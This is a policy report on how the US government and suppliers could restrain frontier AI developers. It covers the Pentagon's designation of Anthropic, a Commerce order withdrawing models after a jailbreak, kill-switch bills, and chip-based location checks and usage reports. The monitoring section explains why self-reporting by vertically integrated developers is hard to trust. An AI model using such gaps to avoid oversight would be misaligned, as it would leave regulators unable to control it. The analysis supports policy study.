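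All of these controls exist to keep military technology from a rival state, but the US military uses American developers' models. So an allied government would be unlikely to act against one of those developers unless the US government asked it to.

### Washington's two moves against Anthropic

The US government came closest to cutting off a developer's computing power in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk" and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity" with it, according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026).

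Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, supply most of Anthropic's computing power. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Anthropic couldn't operate if the two companies obeyed the Pentagon. Amazon would also have had to abandon a company in which it had invested about $8 billion, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*.

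Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that the law didn't permit this. The statute Hegseth appeared to use lets the Pentagon exclude a company from bidding, reject it when evaluating bids, or tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor on a covered system. None of these powers stops Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic for commercial work. Congress passed a separate law to impose comparable restrictions on Huawei.

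The courts have ruled partly for Anthropic and partly for the Pentagon. The Pentagon relied on two statutes that the government had never used against an American company, Quartz (2026) reported. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The surviving restrictions cover the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. They are much narrower than those Hegseth announced and do not affect Anthropic's cloud contracts.

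An order can do damage even if it has no legal force. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) warned contractors that the Pentagon might enforce the ban informally, such as by favoring companies that dropped Anthropic. Amazon and Google evidently thought the risk was worth taking. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, another major military contractor.

The government's second move, on June 12, did not require a supplier's cooperation. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

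Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without public rulemaking. The legal basis was plausible but uncertain. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but letting one use a model over the internet may not, because the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) never leave the developer's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

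The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The government acted on a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which a former White House official said could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Amazon, which rents servers to Anthropic, reportedly demonstrated the jailbreak to the government. If so, Amazon had more influence by reporting on Anthropic than it ever had by threatening to cut off its servers.

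The June letter took effect faster than any refusal to supply chips could have. It stopped customers from using two models, but Anthropic's American staff could still train the next one, and the company released Fable 5.2 in November.

### Approval without a licensing law

Other developers soon became more cautious. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that a supposedly voluntary program had become compulsory in practice. The president's June 2 order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

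Congress would have to authorize a formal licensing requirement, because no agency has the authority to license AI models, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). The administration has continued to rely on cooperation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

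Informal control is flexible, but officials can use it selectively. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the result as arbitrary licensing after the fact. The administration acted against Anthropic but defended xAI's turbines in court. A developer's relations with the White House may therefore affect how the government treats it as much as the danger of its models does.

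### Existing laws that might direct a cutoff

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the existing law most likely to affect a developer's physical supplies. Title I lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense, as Hot Air's *Presidential power is limited but vast* (2020) notes. For example, the president might order a turbine maker to fill military orders first, which would delay a developer's new power plant. But the order would require a real defense need for the turbines.

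The Act is better suited to forcing a company to supply something than to stopping it from doing so. If an American memory maker refused to sell to a developer that the Pentagon relied on, the president could try to use Title I to make it sell. Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic cooperate, days before he tried to drive away its suppliers.

Lawyers disagree about how far existing powers could extend. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, found no good basis in the Act for making developers submit models for testing. They also dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict transactions during an emergency that originates abroad. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* gives a more favorable assessment of both laws, and of conditions on federal funding, but concludes that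 a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

Recent rulings favor the skeptics. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president's authority to "regulate" imports under the emergency powers law didn't include imposing tariffs. A president who used the same law to stop one American company from importing its own chips would face a similar objection, that Congress never clearly granted that power.

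### Bills that would act on models directly

Members of Congress have proposed bills that would fill the gap by regulating models instead of their supplies. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Main power | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a dangerous system slowed or shut down | Applies to systems that can cause catastrophic harm |
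| FRONTIER Act | Commerce could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before release | Relies on outside organizations to test models |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would test models inside companies, and Commerce could block them | Most measures start after 18 months |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*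 (2026).

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the other three bills. It covers models that a developer uses only internally, which a ban on public release would miss. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much goes into developing them. CAISI could therefore cap a developer's use of chips without asking TSMC to withhold any. The 18-month delay is a serious weakness given how fast AI is advancing, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

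A bill's definition of a frontier model could matter more than its penalties. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the bill's July version, which has since been revised. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, some of Anthropic's frontier models used fewer, so that threshold would have missed several of the models that most concern the bill's supporters.

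Some employees of AI developers want the government to be able to slow their companies down. According to Rep. George Whitesides, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Whitesides is a sponsor of a bill that would have CAISI track how far AI systems improve themselves, but the bill would give officials no power to stop anything.

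Vertical integration still affects how officials could enforce a shutdown. If OpenAI ignored an order, officials could direct Oracle or Microsoft to close its access. xAI and Google control most of their own computers, so officials would have to compel the companies themselves or cut off their power. A kill switch that only the developer can operate is of little use if the developer refuses to comply.

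### Why suppliers rarely refuse a large customer

Google used about 13 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, but during the current shortage TSMC could probably sell that capacity to someone else within months. The prospect of lost sales is therefore less likely to stop a supplier from cutting off a customer now than it would be in an ordinary market.

Long contracts make it more expensive for a supplier to refuse a developer. Suppose a developer pays a memory maker $4 billion in advance toward a $10 billion production line, in return for five years of output. If the memory maker backs out after a year, it has to return most of the money, may owe damages and must find another buyer for four years of memory. Finding one is easy during a shortage, but memory prices have repeatedly collapsed after periods of heavy investment, and a prepaid contract is most valuable to the memory maker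 when they do.

Custom chips can make refusing even more expensive for a supplier. Nvidia can sell a GPU it withholds from one customer to another, but Broadcom can't freely sell a TPU that Google designed. If Broadcom stopped deliveries, it could be left with months of unfinished chips that nobody else was entitled to buy, and Google could move its next design to MediaTek. TSMC would have the same problem with wafers already in production, though it could give later production slots to another customer. Memory makers could resell their product most easily, so they would lose the least by refusing.

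The greater harm to TSMC would be to its reputation. Companies send it their most valuable designs partly because it doesn't compete with them or take sides. If TSMC cut off a developer over that developer's safety practices, all its other customers would have to consider whether they might be next, and would have a reason to pay Samsung or Intel to become a real alternative. Google's reported packaging order shows that large customers are already willing to try an alternative.

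Suppliers could avoid some of these costs by acting together, but if SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron agreed to boycott a developer, the developer could sue them under antitrust law. Ball and Frazier note that Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law. The government would have to sponsor such an agreement, so the decision would no longer be the suppliers' own.

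The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on how the department could use its product, which is a warning to any supplier that wants to impose conditions. A chipmaker that demanded safety commitments from xAI might expect similar treatment, because the Pentagon has told a court that it needs Grok.

A supplier would be more willing to refuse to supply a developer if it saw a threat to itself, such as unpaid bills, stolen designs or a government penalty for continuing to sell. None of these threats depends on how the developer trains or tests its models.

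### Oversight through chip sellers

Some proposals would use chips to monitor developers instead of withholding them. In a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

*d* ≤ *ct*/2

where *d* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between question and answer. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down its position. A usage report would go further and record, for example, how many chips worked together and for how long, which could reveal a large training run.

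Both methods need a key and software that the user can't alter. When Nvidia sells a GPU to xAI, Nvidia could install both, and regulators could hold Nvidia responsible for them. But Google designs its TPUs and is also their main user, so if it held the keys too, it would be reporting on itself. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and about three quarters of that was in TPUs. A scheme that worked only through outside sellers would therefore have missed roughly 19 percent of the world total at Google alone (0.25 × 0.75).

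The loss is smaller for location checks, because their main purpose is to detect smuggling and regulators already know where a gigawatt campus in Indiana is. From a domestic developer, a regulator would instead need usage reports, which are harder to trust when that developer controls the whole system. Chips that Google or Amazon rents to Anthropic are a partial exception, because the designer and the user are different companies.

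A separate seller isn't necessarily a reliable monitor either, because a company that profits from each sale has little reason to look closely at where its products go. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about the diversion, Hashim and colleagues report.

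Regulators could instead use the foundry to get a reliable count of custom chips. The US government already relies on foundries and packaging companies to help enforce its export controls on China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule to help them comply. TSMC could report how many accelerators it made for each designer, and an independent laboratory could install the keys before delivery. To learn what the chips were computing, officials would still need either data center software that the developer couldn't change or evaluators of the kind the SAFE AI Act proposes.

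### Whether leverage has shrunk, moved or never existed

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett comes closest to the view that outside leverage is disappearing, but he attributes this more to better algorithms and the spread of chips than to vertical integration. Broadcom's Hock Tan makes the corresponding commercial argument, telling leading developers not to depend on someone else's GPU.

The evidence supports this view for suppliers close to the developer. Cloud companies can't cut off xAI's access to Colossus, and a utility can't keep a site waiting years for power if the site has its own turbines. But the view fails further back in the supply chain, where nobody has yet shown that a developer can replace TSMC, the memory makers or the gas pipelines.

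Akimitsu's concentration figures suggest instead that leverage has moved to fewer and stronger chokepoints. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* draws on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, political scientists who study how states use control of a network's crucial points to decide who gets access. The essay argues that the Trump administration increasingly governs this way, rewarding allies and punishing enemies without ordinary rulemaking.

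TSMC could halt the growth of almost any leading developer, which no cloud company or utility can do. But that power may not be usable, because TSMC has little reason to cut off a developer's chips, Taiwan has strong reasons not to force a cutoff, and American export law also weighs against one. The administration has had more success using the release of finished models as a chokepoint, which required no help from TSMC.

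The legal analyses by Ball and Frazier and by Endrias and Rozenshtein support the most skeptical position, that withholding physical supplies was never a practical way to pressure a domestic company, though they addressed particular orders and made narrower claims. Anthropic's experience mostly supports them. The attempt to drive away its cloud suppliers failed, while the letter about its models worked the same day.

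"Never" is still too strong. Hegseth's order failed because the statute was too narrow, and Congress could write a broader one, as it did for Huawei. Amazon and Google could also have decided that their Pentagon contracts were worth more than Anthropic's business. If a developer defied a lawful shutdown order, officials might need to stop its computers physically. They could do that with a court order and access to the site's substation and gas valve, without having to persuade a foundry in Taiwan.
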